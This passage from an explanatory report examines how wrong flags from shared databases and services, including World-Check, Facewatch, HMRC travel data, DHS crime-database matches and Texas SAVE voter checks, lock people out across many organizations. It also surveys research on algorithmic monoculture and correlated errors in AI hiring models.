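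The mosque first learned of the profile from the BBC in June 2015, eleven months after the letter. It sued for libel in March 2016, and Thomson Reuters apologized in the High Court on February 1, 2017, according to Inforrm's *Statement in Open Court, World-Check database apologises to Mosque over "terrorism" allegation* (2017). The Baron's *Thomson Reuters agrees to pay damages to mosque over false 'terrorism' allegation* (2017) reports that the company removed the allegations and paid £10,000 in damages plus costs. The mosque's lawyer said in Middle East Eye's *UK mosque wins apology over 'terrorism' database listing* that his firm could not have linked World-Check to the closure without the BBC's report.

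The link between the mosque's World-Check profile and HSBC's closure of its account was still an inference. A senior government official told the BBC that there was "a definite connection" between the closures and a government review of the Muslim Brotherhood, which had begun three months before HSBC sent its letters. One of the mosque's trustees was reportedly a senior Brotherhood figure. If the review was HSBC's real reason, correcting the profile would not have restored the account. The mosque could win its libel case without proving why HSBC closed the account, because it sued over what World-Check had published.

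The correction seems to have spread better than in the other chains. World-Check sent its users a clarification, according to Middle East Eye, and the mosque's chairman expected letters to go to every bank and government department with access to the profile. But HSBC was not a party to the settlement and had no duty under it to reopen the account. By 2015 the mosque had moved to a small Islamic bank after other high street banks turned it away.

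Later disputes were similar. In January 2020 World-Check listed Mehmet Baltaci, a London businessman, as an alleged associate of two suspected members of a banned Turkish movement. Banks soon closed more than ten of his accounts in three countries. He sued that December and settled in April 2023. World-Check's new owner, Refinitiv, paid him £10,000 in damages and about £180,000 in legal costs, according to The Telegraph's *Database giant used by banks wrongly flagged up businessman*. Refinitiv said it does not draw conclusions about individuals or make financial decisions. Few people could risk £180,000 to correct a database entry, even if they might eventually recover it.

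Challenging a listing in court remains difficult. In April 2026 Refinitiv settled a case on the first day of the trial and agreed to remove the profiles of two children, whom World-Check had listed because their grandparents were politically exposed persons (people with prominent public roles), according to Inforrm's *Law and Media Round Up* (2026). Two months later a man who wanted to know who had created his entry lost his case because he had not validly served the claim, according to 5RB's *Judgment in Tian v Refinitiv Ltd* (2026). A bank that wanted to help such a customer might be unable to, because many compliance databases have terms of service that prohibit showing people the reports about them, according to the law firm Gherson's *Information on a compliance database file is wrong*.

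### Facewatch and the shops

Facewatch is a British company that runs a facial recognition watchlist for shops. Staff at subscribing stores report anyone they reasonably suspect of crime or disorder, whether or not the person has been convicted, with a photo and a short summary. Facewatch turns the photo into a numerical template, and cameras at store entrances compare customers' faces with it. A report from one store reaches other subscribers within about eight miles in London and 46 miles in very rural areas. These details come from SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), which relies heavily on a 2022 complaint by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, so Facewatch may have changed some of them since.

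Nobody tells people that they are on the list. Byron Long, 66, found out in April 2025, when staff at a B&M store in Cardiff told him he was barred for stealing £75 worth of goods three weeks earlier. CCTV confirmed that he had paid for a £7 packet of cat treats. B&M apologized and offered him a £25 voucher, which he refused. The original accusation probably came from B&M's own staff, so Facewatch may only have passed the store's mistake back to it. But the system is meant to send such reports to other shops too, and those shops would have had no CCTV footage of his purchase.

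In February 2026, staff at a Home Bargains store told Ian Clayton, a retired health and safety professional, to put everything down and leave. He called the number on Facewatch's poster and reached a recording telling callers to email. He had to formally request his data to learn that someone had wrongly linked him to a shoplifting incident.

Other errors happen after the match. At a Sainsbury's in south London, the system produced an alert about one man and staff ejected another, Warren Rajah, who had to send Facewatch his passport and a photo of his face to show that he wasn't on the list. On August 6, 2026, staff at another Sainsbury's told Matt Arnold to leave because of an alleged incident earlier that week, and directed him to Facewatch, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury's pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected*. Retail Customer Experience's *UK supermarket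 pauses facial recognition system after customer wrongly accused* (2026) reports that Sainsbury's later apologized, suspended the system at that store and said that its own employees had mishandled a valid alert. Someone at the store could therefore have explained the mistake, but staff had referred Arnold to Facewatch.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, had examined Facewatch years before these incidents. In February 2022 it told the company it had breached data protection law in eight ways, including by failing to be fair and transparent and by unlawfully using data about alleged offenses, but it later closed the case without enforcement. After the Rajah incident, the ICO said that the technology can help retailers detect and prevent crime, according to Newswav's *Sainsbury's shopper felt like a criminal after facial recognition error*. The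 ICO's approach may have improved the system, but it left people like Long to find their own remedy. Big Brother Watch complained to the ICO on his behalf.

Facewatch is also starting to pass its flags to the police. *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the company was preparing to alert the police within about four seconds when some people on its list enter a shop. In October it began testing a separate service that sends case files to participating police forces, which it declined to name. A wrong entry could then lead to a police stop as well as an ejection, and the person might not know which force had received it. Sainsbury's planned to expand its use of the system from 55 stores to more than 200 by Christmas.

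### Signals shared between online platforms

Online platforms share flags too, mostly to fight child sexual abuse. The older method uses hashes, digital fingerprints of images. Google contributes millions of them to a database at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), and other companies compare their users' files with that database. NCMEC's staff also add newly reported images. When Mark's wife learned this, she deleted the photos of their son from her iPhone, in case Apple flagged her account too.

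A hash can only lead to someone who has the image. Members of Lantern, a program of the industry group Tech Coalition, go further by sharing signals about abuse that may include personal data. Google is a member. Sharing these signals is useful because an offender can approach a child on one platform and move the conversation to another, leaving neither company with enough information to act. But a signal that identifies a person can also affect someone who has never posted anything wrong on the second platform.

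Suppose a company wrongly flags a father and shares his email address with other companies. If they use the flag only as a reason to review his account, they will probably find nothing and leave it alone. But if they treat the flag as proof, he could lose several accounts without learning why, much as the mosque lost its accounts with banks.

Appeals are harder to arrange for signals than for accounts. Google says it reinstates an account after a successful appeal, but it doesn't say whether it also withdraws any hashes or signals it shared, so other companies might keep the flag.

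### How common are these lockouts?

The people affected by an error are easier to count when it happens inside one company. In July 2026 Washenko reported, in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*, that the bug may have led to around 8,200 wrongful bans on the chat platform. Because the bug was in Discord's own systems, Discord appears to have been both source and enforcer. A company in that position can search its own records for the people affected and reverse the bans without persuading anyone else. Counting the London drivers affected by wrong checks would require Uber's records of failed checks, TfL's records of revocations, and someone to find out which checks were wrong.

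None of the four chains has produced such a count. The ADCU and a partner organization identified seven more drivers who had lost both their work and their licences after failed face checks, but a union hears mainly from its members. Jon Callas of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought there could be "tens, hundreds, thousands more" cases like Mark's, and suspected that most people wrongly accused of child abuse would keep quiet about it. People with a World-Check profile may not know they have one. The mosque's lawyer had 18 clients in 2017 and expected to bring a hundred claims that year, while a solicitor at another firm later reported two or three enquiries a month. Those figures show how many people found a lawyer, not how many had a wrong profile.

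It's hard to tell from the known totals how many people were locked out by mistake. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021, and more than that in the first half of 2022 alone. If between one in a thousand and one in a hundred of the 2021 decisions were wrong, then somewhere from 270 to 2,700 people lost their accounts by mistake. The two fathers' cases are consistent with either rate.

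Facewatch reports 99.98% accuracy, which would mean one error in 5,000. But SmarterArticles points out that this is the company's own assessment of its matches and doesn't measure whether an accusation was true. The system presumably recognized Byron Long's face correctly, and Sainsbury's said the technology had worked in Warren Rajah's case, so both ejections could count as successes.

Case reports also leave out correct flags. Sainsbury's claimed that logged incidents fell 46% with Facewatch, and TfL had a real problem with unauthorized drivers. NCMEC said that in 2021 it alerted the authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims. That total included Mark's and Cassio's sons, but most of the children may well have needed help.

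## What happened when one public body's data triggered another's sanction?

Auditors, legislators and judges can make public bodies disclose the kind of records that Uber, HSBC and Facewatch have kept private, so it is easier to find out how many of the public bodies' flags were wrong. Three recent cases are well documented. The UK's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), suspended child benefit because of Home Office travel data. US officials terminated foreign students' immigration records after finding their names in a crime database. Texas counties asked registered voters to prove their citizenship after a federal check flagged them.

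| | UK child benefit, 2025 | US student records, 2025 | Texas voter roll, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Home Office | Department of Homeland Security, using a police database | Federal citizenship check (SAVE) |
| Enforcer | HMRC | Immigration officials, the State Department and universities | Counties |
| Matching rule | Apparently abroad for 12 weeks or more | Name and identity match an entry in the database | Federal records suggest the voter isn't a citizen |
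| Flagged | 23,794 suspensions | About 6,400 names | 2,724 voters |
| Known errors | About 14,400 eligible claimants | 23 mistaken identities, and an unknown number of matches that didn't justify termination | At least 33 citizens, from a partial count |
| Burden on the person | Prove UK residence | No chance to respond, so many sued | Prove citizenship within 30 days |
| Main route to correction | Mass recheck after pressure from MPs and the press | Court orders | State check of driver's license records |

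### Child benefit and the missing return journeys

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Most claimants must live in the UK, but a parent may have no contact with HMRC between the first claim and the child's sixteenth birthday, so payments to a family that has emigrated can continue for years. To find such families, HMRC arranged to compare its records with the Home Office's travel data. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC supplied claimants' names, birth dates, addresses and National Insurance numbers. The Home Office told HMRC which of them appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

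The travel data had known gaps. It came mainly from details that airlines submit before a flight, so a parent who canceled a trip at the last minute could still appear to have left. It also covered only flights, so a parent could appear never to have returned if they flew out and took a ferry home, or flew back to Dublin and crossed the land border home to Belfast. The Home Office warned HMRC that this data alone was not enough to determine residence. An HMRC official later told MPs that the data should be only "the start of an enquiry", according to PublicTechnology (2026).

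In a 2024 pilot, experienced HMRC staff first searched payroll records for signs that a flagged parent still worked in the UK, which removed about one match in eight. HMRC then opened 3,656 enquiries and found 61% of those claimants ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit checks.

For the full scheme, which began in August 2025, HMRC moved the payroll check from the start of the process to the end. The experienced staff weren't available, and HMRC thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. The Home Office also searched five years of travel instead of 12 months, a change HMRC hadn't planned and noticed only after the rollout had begun. As a result, HMRC investigated some parents over absences that had ended before their child was born.

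By October HMRC had opened enquiries into 23,794 claimants and suspended their child benefit at the start of each enquiry. It suspended Eve Craven's payments after she took a five-day trip to New York with her son, according to BBC News' *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments*.

Most of the suspensions turned out to be wrong. By July 27, 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of the claimants as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible, according to Marks (2026), a letter from HMRC's chief executive to Parliament's Treasury Committee. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 claimants (90%) were eligible. The pilot might have exposed the Dublin problem, but it had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland.

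Other published totals differ widely. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* put the number of wrongly suspended families above 17,000. That is close to the number of payments HMRC had reinstated by January 2026, which was over 70% of suspended payments according to the Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026). HMRC later confirmed fewer people as eligible, so some of the restored payments probably went to people who no longer qualified. A National Audit Office press release mentions "over 8000" eligible claimants, which seems to leave out 5,327 people HMRC cleared through payroll records.

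Early figures also greatly overstated the scheme's error rate, because ineligible claims took longer to confirm. At the end of December 2025, only 8% of the closed cases were ineligible. Two months later the figure was 41%.

### Students in a crime database

US universities report on their foreign students through SEVIS, a database run by Immigration and Customs Enforcement, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). In March 2025, DHS began checking almost 1.3 million students against the National Crime Information Center, a police database. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025) records Andre Watson, a senior DHS official, explaining the process to a judge that April. The comparison produced over 16,000 hits. Staff checked whether each pair of records described the same person,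 and DHS sent about 6,400 names to the State Department, which revoked more than 3,000 visas.

Emails about one batch show how quickly the two departments acted. On the afternoon of April 1, DHS sent the State Department 735 names for "any action deemed appropriate". At 3:35 the next afternoon, a State Department official replied with two lists of students. The official asked DHS how to prioritize revoking the visas of those on the first list, and asked it to terminate the SEVIS records of those on the second, who had no valid visa to revoke. Fifteen minutes later, a DHS manager told staff to terminate everyone's SEVIS record.

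The crime database includes missing people and people whom the police arrested but prosecutors never charged, so an entry doesn't mean that someone has committed a crime. Under federal regulations, a student can lose status over a conviction for a violent crime that carries a possible sentence of more than a year. Mansi Reddy Bushireddy had only a misdemeanor shoplifting charge, dismissed in 2023. Her entry in the government's spreadsheet showed the dismissal in capital letters. In March 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Bushireddy v. Lyons* that ICE had acted arbitrarily in terminating her record. In *Mashatti v. Lyons* (2026), a case in the same court, ICE hadn't known the outcome of another student's drunk-driving charge when it acted.

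The number of errors therefore depends on what counts as one. The government reported 23 false matches, about 0.4% of the 6,400 names, in which the student and the person in the police record were different people. Bushireddy and Mashatti were both matched correctly. The mistake in their cases was treating an arrest as a breach of the visa rules, and the government's quality check covered only identity. An official estimated that ICE's student program terminated about 5,500 records between January and early May 2025, compared with about six in all of 2024. The rulings don't establish how many of those students had a conviction that would have justified termination.

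Universities then had to work out what a terminated record meant. Bushireddy first heard about hers from the University of Texas at Arlington, which passed on the government's reason, a criminal records check "and/or" a revoked visa. She had to guess which charge it meant. At the April hearing, the government's lawyer said that termination was a red flag for universities and other agencies to follow up, and that a student's obligations afterwards depended "on how the school reacts". But DHS's website told students whose records showed a violation of status to apply for reinstatement or leave the country immediately. The lawyer conceded that the violation category was not the best choice and guessed that someone had used it as a catchall.

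A university that accepted the entry as accurate would have ended a student's right to work because of a badly chosen menu option. Judge Sooknanan did not accept that termination was only a prompt for further enquiry. She asked why ICE had done it to thousands of students if it had no effect on their status.

### Voters and the SAVE check

SAVE, or Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements, is a federal service that states use to check whether people qualify for public benefits. In 2025 the Trump administration made it free for states and easier to search, and encouraged them to run their voter rolls through it. Texas checked more than 18 million voters and identified 2,724 potential noncitizens, or about one voter in 6,600, according to the Texas Secretary of State. In October 2025 the state sent the names to counties to investigate.

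Counties mailed notices giving voters 30 days to reply with documents that proved their citizenship. One election official told The Texas Tribune that many counties weren't comfortable "blindly canceling voters" without knowing why SAVE had listed them. A spokesperson for the secretary of state replied that counties had confirmed "a handful" of the voters as citizens, and said this showed the process was working.

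Many of the flagged people had registered to vote through the Department of Public Safety (DPS), the state agency that issues driver's licenses. DPS requires people who register there to prove their citizenship, and it keeps copies of the proof. Celia Israel, the voter registrar in Travis County, which includes Austin, asked the state to check the county's 97 flagged voters against DPS records, and the state did so (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The state found that some flagged voters had already given DPS proof of citizenship and told counties to immediately reinstate those they had removed, according to The Fulcrum's *Texas Confirms Some Flagged As Potential Noncitizens on Voter Rolls*.

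Nobody has a reliable total of the citizens flagged in Texas. Votebeat, a news organization that covers elections, asked 24 counties, and those that replied had found a total of at least 33, according to The Texas Tribune. There could be more, because voters who never replied to the notice could also be citizens. Officials in 11 counties counted at least 218 flagged people who had registered through DPS. If DPS followed its own rules, it should hold proof that these people are citizens, but Israel thought the findings also raised questions about how DPS registers voters. Someone would have to check the documents to know which of the two agencies had made the mistake.

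As with the screening firm in Ruth's story, rare errors could still make up most of the list. If SAVE wrongly flagged one citizen in 10,000, it would flag about 1,800 citizens among 18 million voters. That would be two-thirds of the list if the whole list contained 2,724 names. At a rate of one in 100,000, it would flag 180 citizens, or about 7% of the list. The published figures aren't enough to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

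### Who checked before acting?

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making. Its staff used guidance to decide whether to open each enquiry and suspend each payment, and they read the evidence that claimants sent in. DHS assigned 10 to 20 employees, along with contractors, to its matches, and Texas left removals to county officials. In each case, officials acted on automated matches rather than software imposing a sanction by itself, so a rule that applied only to fully automated decisions might not cover any of them.

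The distinction made little difference to a parent who lost her payments, because the officials who acted often checked little beyond the match. In all three cases the government already held evidence that would have exposed at least some of the errors. HMRC had the payroll records, DHS had the word "DISMISSED" in its spreadsheet, and DPS in Texas had copies of passports and other documents. Israel told The Texas Tribune (2025) that officials had a responsibility to use such tools before asking voters to prove anything.

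In Britain, HMRC had cleared 14,156 people by April 2026, 5,327 of them through payroll records. If it had checked those records before suspending payments, it could have spared more than a third of the people whose payments it wrongly suspended. The other 8,829 would still have lost their payments, because payroll records don't cover parents who are self-employed or have no job. This estimate is rough, because the check HMRC used in the rollout was simpler than the one in the pilot and tended to favor claimants, so a few of the 5,327 may not have been eligible.

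No outside body was in a position to notice that HMRC had dropped the payroll check. A cross-government board had approved the data sharing between HMRC and the Home Office, but its remit covered only the sharing, and each department was responsible for how it used the results. After the pilot, HMRC had no duty to tell the board or the Home Office about changes to its process, and it told neither before the board gave its final approval. The board says it would normally expect to hear about major changes, and it now asks departments about them once a year. The Home Office could therefore warn that its flags needed further checks without learning whether anyone did those checks. Cobbe and colleagues' concept of the accountability horizon describes much the same problem among private companies.

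No single senior official at HMRC was responsible for the scheme. At a workshop in May 2025, operations, analysis and policy staff agreed to move the payroll check without formally assessing the risk. They focused on detecting fraud. HMRC had recognized in an earlier equality analysis that the scheme would catch some eligible parents, but described the effect on them as a "small additional administrational burden".

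### Who had to prove what?

HMRC's standard letter asked for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from the family doctor. Travel to most European countries also meant answering 73 questions on a 14-page form, 27 of them about the parent's partner. HMRC believes that most claimants got this longer form but can't say how many. A missing return journey in the Home Office's data, perhaps from several years before, was enough to stop the payments, and the parent then had to account for the journey.

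HMRC ended payments to people who didn't reply, so the 9,300 claimants it recorded as ineligible may include eligible parents who missed the letter or gave up. It confirmed the eligibility of about 9,100 people, not counting those it cleared automatically through payroll records. If one in ten eligible parents not cleared automatically never replied, HMRC would have recorded about 1,000 eligible parents as ineligible. HMRC probably also cleared some ineligible claimants, because it later let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents.

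Australia's earlier Robodebt scheme also used another agency's data to shift the burden of proof. It took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and asked welfare recipients to explain any difference from what they had reported. Suppose a man earned A$26,000 between July and December, the first half of Australia's tax year, then lost his job and claimed benefits until June. Averaging would give him an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so he would appear to have hidden income throughout his time on benefits, even if he and the tax office had both reported his earnings accurately. To clear himself, he would need old payslips, perhaps from an employer that no longer existed.

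Texas voters had a simpler task, since one document could settle the question. But a voter who had already shown a passport at a license office had to show it again, and could lose their registration by missing the letter. Neither department asked the students anything before ICE terminated their records. A lawyer with about 125 clients told the court that none of them had received notice. Akshar Patel, the student whose case prompted the April hearing, had already disclosed his dismissed reckless driving case to the government at least twice. He could probably have resolved the matter with one letter if anyone had asked.

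### What reversed the decisions?

British claimants could ask HMRC to reconsider and then appeal, but far more of them got their money back through a mass recheck. HMRC noticed the problem in mid-October 2025, when calls from claimants rose sharply, and MPs and journalists took it up at about the same time. By the end of the month, HMRC had stopped opening new enquiries and begun checking payroll records for everyone whose payments it had suspended. By mid-November, it had restored payments to the 5,327 people it cleared this way.

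Between March and July 2026, the number of people HMRC classed as ineligible fell from 9,600 to 9,300 as it reconsidered cases, according to Marks. The audit came too late to help restore many payments, because HMRC had finished 93% of the enquiries into eligible claimants by December 2025 and the auditors didn't publish their findings until June 2026. But the audit is the main reason people outside HMRC know why the payroll check disappeared. HMRC says it apologized and backdated the payments it restored. By April 2026 it had also paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63 each.

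Many of the students sued in April 2025, and judges across the country ordered ICE to restore their records. ICE then restored every record it had terminated under the initiative, including those of students who hadn't sued. JURIST's *US federal judge blocks Trump administration from terminating international student visas* (2025) reports that in May a judge granted nationwide relief so that students could study or work without the threat of another termination. A relatively small number of lawsuits helped thousands of people, but only students who could afford a lawyer could sue.

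ICE made Bushireddy's record active again, but this did not undo the State Department's revocation of her visa. She would need a new visa to return if she visited her family in India, and courts generally can't review a consulate's refusal to issue one. Her SEVIS history will also still show the termination and the later restoration, because ICE says it cannot delete past events, so a future official could see both entries and wonder what she had done.

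In March 2026, a Boston judge allowed a group of universities to proceed with a lawsuit that directly challenges the mass revocation of visas, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal* (2026). The State Department has continued to revoke visas. It reported revoking 8,000 student visas during 2025, most of them after encounters with the police, according to the American Institute of Physics, which tracks the policy and could not tell whether officials were still relying on simple database matches.

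In Texas, the outcome for voters depended largely on their county. Israel pressed the state to use its own records, and the result helped voters elsewhere. A less persistent registrar could have mailed the notices, waited 30 days and removed anyone who didn't answer. Advocacy groups have also sued the federal government over the changes to SAVE.

HMRC changed its procedure the most. When it restarted the scheme in March 2026, it put the payroll check back at the start, added ferry and rail journeys to the data, excluded people in Northern Ireland who had traveled to Ireland, and gave claimants a month to reply before it suspended any payments. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding almost half of those claimants ineligible. That is better than the 39% in the first rollout, but the early results of that rollout were a poor guide to the final ones.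 HMRC now expects to save less than it first estimated and has proposed searching a longer period of travel to make up some of the difference.

ICE issued a new policy on terminations in April 2025, but it gives students little protection. ICE can terminate a record when there is objective evidence that a student has stopped complying with the terms of their status "for any reason", and the policy doesn't specify whether an arrest is enough. ICE said it had no plans to terminate Mashatti's record again over the same arrest. In July 2026, the judge noted that this statement would not stop ICE from terminating his record for a similar reason, and ruled in his favor.

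## What changes when many organizations use the same AI service?

Someone who loses a bank account can usually apply to another bank, whereas a parent who loses child benefit has nowhere else to claim it. Going elsewhere is often quicker than an appeal, and it can work even if nobody admits a mistake, but only if the next organization reaches its own view. Ruth's three banks all bought the same screening service, so she would have gained nothing by moving from one to another.

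Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the term to cover systems that share only some parts, such as training data. They named the harm that may result outcome homogenization, which means that the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker they deal with. This can happen even when organizations don't share a list, because each may run its own check and still get the same wrong answer.

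### Measuring who is rejected everywhere

Some people will be unlucky everywhere even if every system works independently, so Bommasani and colleagues compare the observed rate with the rate that chance would produce. If *k* systems reject shares *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on of the same population, their measure is

*H* = (share of people whom all *k* systems reject) ÷ (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ)

A value of 1 means that rejections fall on the same people as often as they would by chance, and a higher value means that this happens more often.

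Suppose three banks screen the same 10,000 honest customers, and each wrongly rejects 100 of them (1%). If their errors are independent, the expected share rejected by all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. The table compares this with two other possibilities.

| The banks' systems | Wrong rejections in total | People rejected at least once | People rejected by all three | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
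| Independent | 300 | About 297 | 0.01 on average | 1 |
| Partly alike | 300 | 260 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Identical | 300 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

Someone whom one bank wrongly rejects has a 99.99% chance that at least one of the others will accept them if the banks' systems are independent, but no chance if the systems are identical. This is true even though each bank has a 1% error rate in every row.

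*H* can mislead on its own because its maximum depends on how common rejection is. If three identical systems each rejected half of all applicants, *H* would be only 4, even though all three would reject the same people. Interpreting *H* therefore also requires the number of people rejected everywhere.

### Do shared systems reject the same people?

In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues tested the effect of shared training data. In one experiment, they used US census records to train three models, which predicted whether people had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. They trained the models on either the same sample of people or separate samples of the same population. Across their datasets, sharing a sample generally made the models fail the same individuals more often, although it barely changed their error rates. The effect was stronger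 for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compared groups could miss it.

Systems that shared a model did not consistently produce more similar outcomes. For photos of faces, systems built on the same large pretrained model produced less similar outcomes than systems trained from scratch. If two banks use the same underlying AI model, it is worth checking whether they reject the same customers, but the shared model alone doesn't show that they do.

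The best evidence from real decisions comes from pymetrics, a hiring vendor whose clients had applicants play online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the results of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics trained its models on each client's own employees, but it reused each applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone at several employers.

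Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation from the software for any of them. Among those who applied to ten, 4% received none. If rejections had been independent, at the average rate of 41.8% for every position, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. For every number of applications, the observed rate was also higher than the researchers' own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate.

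Applicants could still get a recommendation elsewhere if they applied widely enough. The researchers had pymetrics rescore 939 applicants with 495 of its models, and even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them. But applicants would have needed about 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected by every model below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent. A recommendation only gets an application in front of a recruiter, so getting a job would probably have taken more applications.

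It is harder to say how much of this the vendor caused. The researchers reanalyzed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and found that rejections overlapped about as often as chance predicts. But the résumés in that experiment were designed to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, and recruiters working independently would also tend to reject the weaker ones. The comparison may therefore overstate the effect of using one vendor. The researchers also had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so they couldn't tell how many of the people rejected everywhere would have done well.

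### Would a different vendor help?

Buying a different AI model than its competitors use may not be enough to restore an organization's independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

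The researchers then simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly assigned language model, about 20% got none. Some of them were presumably poor candidates whom every firm was right to reject.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tried to separate agreement about qualifications from shared prejudice. They asked ten newer models from different companies to choose between pairs of invented job applicants, and varied one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest different races, genders and ages. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the other person. If each model's usual choice were an independent coin toss, about 1% of applicants would be excluded.

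The share of applicants the models excluded rose from 5.6% to 17.3% after post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave well. Most of the increase seems to have come from models agreeing more about qualifications, which employers would welcome. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less favorable to older applicants. The finished models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. The experiment used short profiles and fairly small models that anyone can download, so employers' systems might behave differently.

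Correlated errors also make a second opinion less useful. Freiesleben and colleagues treat disagreement among equally good models as grounds to reconsider a decision, but models that share a mistake won't disagree about it. Kim and colleagues found that when one language model graded others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. If a bank asked a second AI model to review Ruth's appeal, that model might likewise accept a mistake it shared with the first.

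The same problem could affect a student whose university punishes her because an AI-writing detector it bought gave her essay a high score, even though the vendor says a score is not a verdict. She asks for a check with another vendor's detector. If both vendors trained on similar essays, both detectors could give a high score to honest work in an unusual style, and the university might wrongly treat the second score as confirmation. Dated drafts of her essay would be much better evidence.

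### Is it wrong to exclude the same people everywhere?

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) summarizes an influential argument by the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that excluding the same people at scale is unfair to them even if the system is accurate overall. An arbitrary rule at one company denies a person one opportunity, but the same rule at every company can exclude them from a whole area of life. This matters even if the people excluded don't share a race or gender, and they may have nothing in common except that the software assesses them incorrectly.

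Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, mention Kyle Behm as a possible case of a shared algorithm shutting someone out of many jobs. After employer after employer rejected him, Behm learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seemingly marked him down because of a mental health condition. But Hedden and Raghavan doubt that sharing an algorithm excludes more people in general. If three people apply for two jobs, one will be left without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Using different algorithms may change who is left out, but not how many.

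Monoculture may help the people who do get jobs. If every employer ranks applicants the same way, a strong applicant gets several offers and can choose among them. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues with a fixed number of jobs, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms used one model. But applying to more firms improved an applicant's chances less. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when firms chose at random, and only about twice as likely when they all used the same model.

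The reply is strong for jobs, but Hedden and Raghavan concede that it fails where nothing limits the number of good outcomes. Their example is film awards, since every awards show could honor the same actor. Most of the lockouts in earlier sections also involve no such limit. A bank doesn't have to close one honest customer's account to open another's, and a shop doesn't have to ban a fixed number of people. In the three-bank example, the identical systems shut 100 people out of banking, while the independent ones shut out almost nobody.

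The identical systems wrongly rejected only 100 people, while the independent ones rejected 297, but concentrating the errors on fewer people probably does more harm. If each rejection did the same harm, the total harm would be equal. But losing one bank account is mostly a nuisance when another bank will open one, while losing access to all of them can leave a person with no way to receive wages or pay rent.

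The advantage of a shared system for appeals is that the error can be corrected in one place. Hedden and Raghavan similarly suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when everyone uses one algorithm. But Ruth benefits only if the screening firm has to consider her appeal.

Monoculture can also hide its own mistakes. If a bank with a different system had accepted Ruth, a year of ordinary payments would have been evidence that the firm was wrong about her. Hedden and Raghavan simulated a version of this problem, in which 1,000 people in turn chose whichever of two options had the better record so far. When everyone saw the same record, they more often failed to discover which option was better than when separate groups kept separate records. An unlucky start could put everyone off the better option, and then nobody tried it again. (Real platforms often reduce this problem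 by deliberately trying options that look worse.)

Sharing a service can hurt the organizations too. Kleinberg and Raghavan modeled two firms that hire one person each, using either their own rankings or a more accurate shared one. Each firm can be better off with the shared ranking whatever the other does, but their two hires can be worse on average than if both had used their own, because the second firm adds no new information. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that such monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it models, though overall welfare could remain high even if a hundred people had no bank account.

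### Mobley v. Workday

If many employers buy the same screening software, a rejected applicant might do better to sue the vendor than to sue each employer. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, tests that approach. The plaintiff says Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*).

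A central question is whether Workday is the employers' agent, meaning that it does part of their hiring for them. If it is, discrimination law could apply to Workday directly. If Workday is only a supplier, applicants would probably have to bring claims against each employer separately, and many employers may not know why the software ranked someone low.

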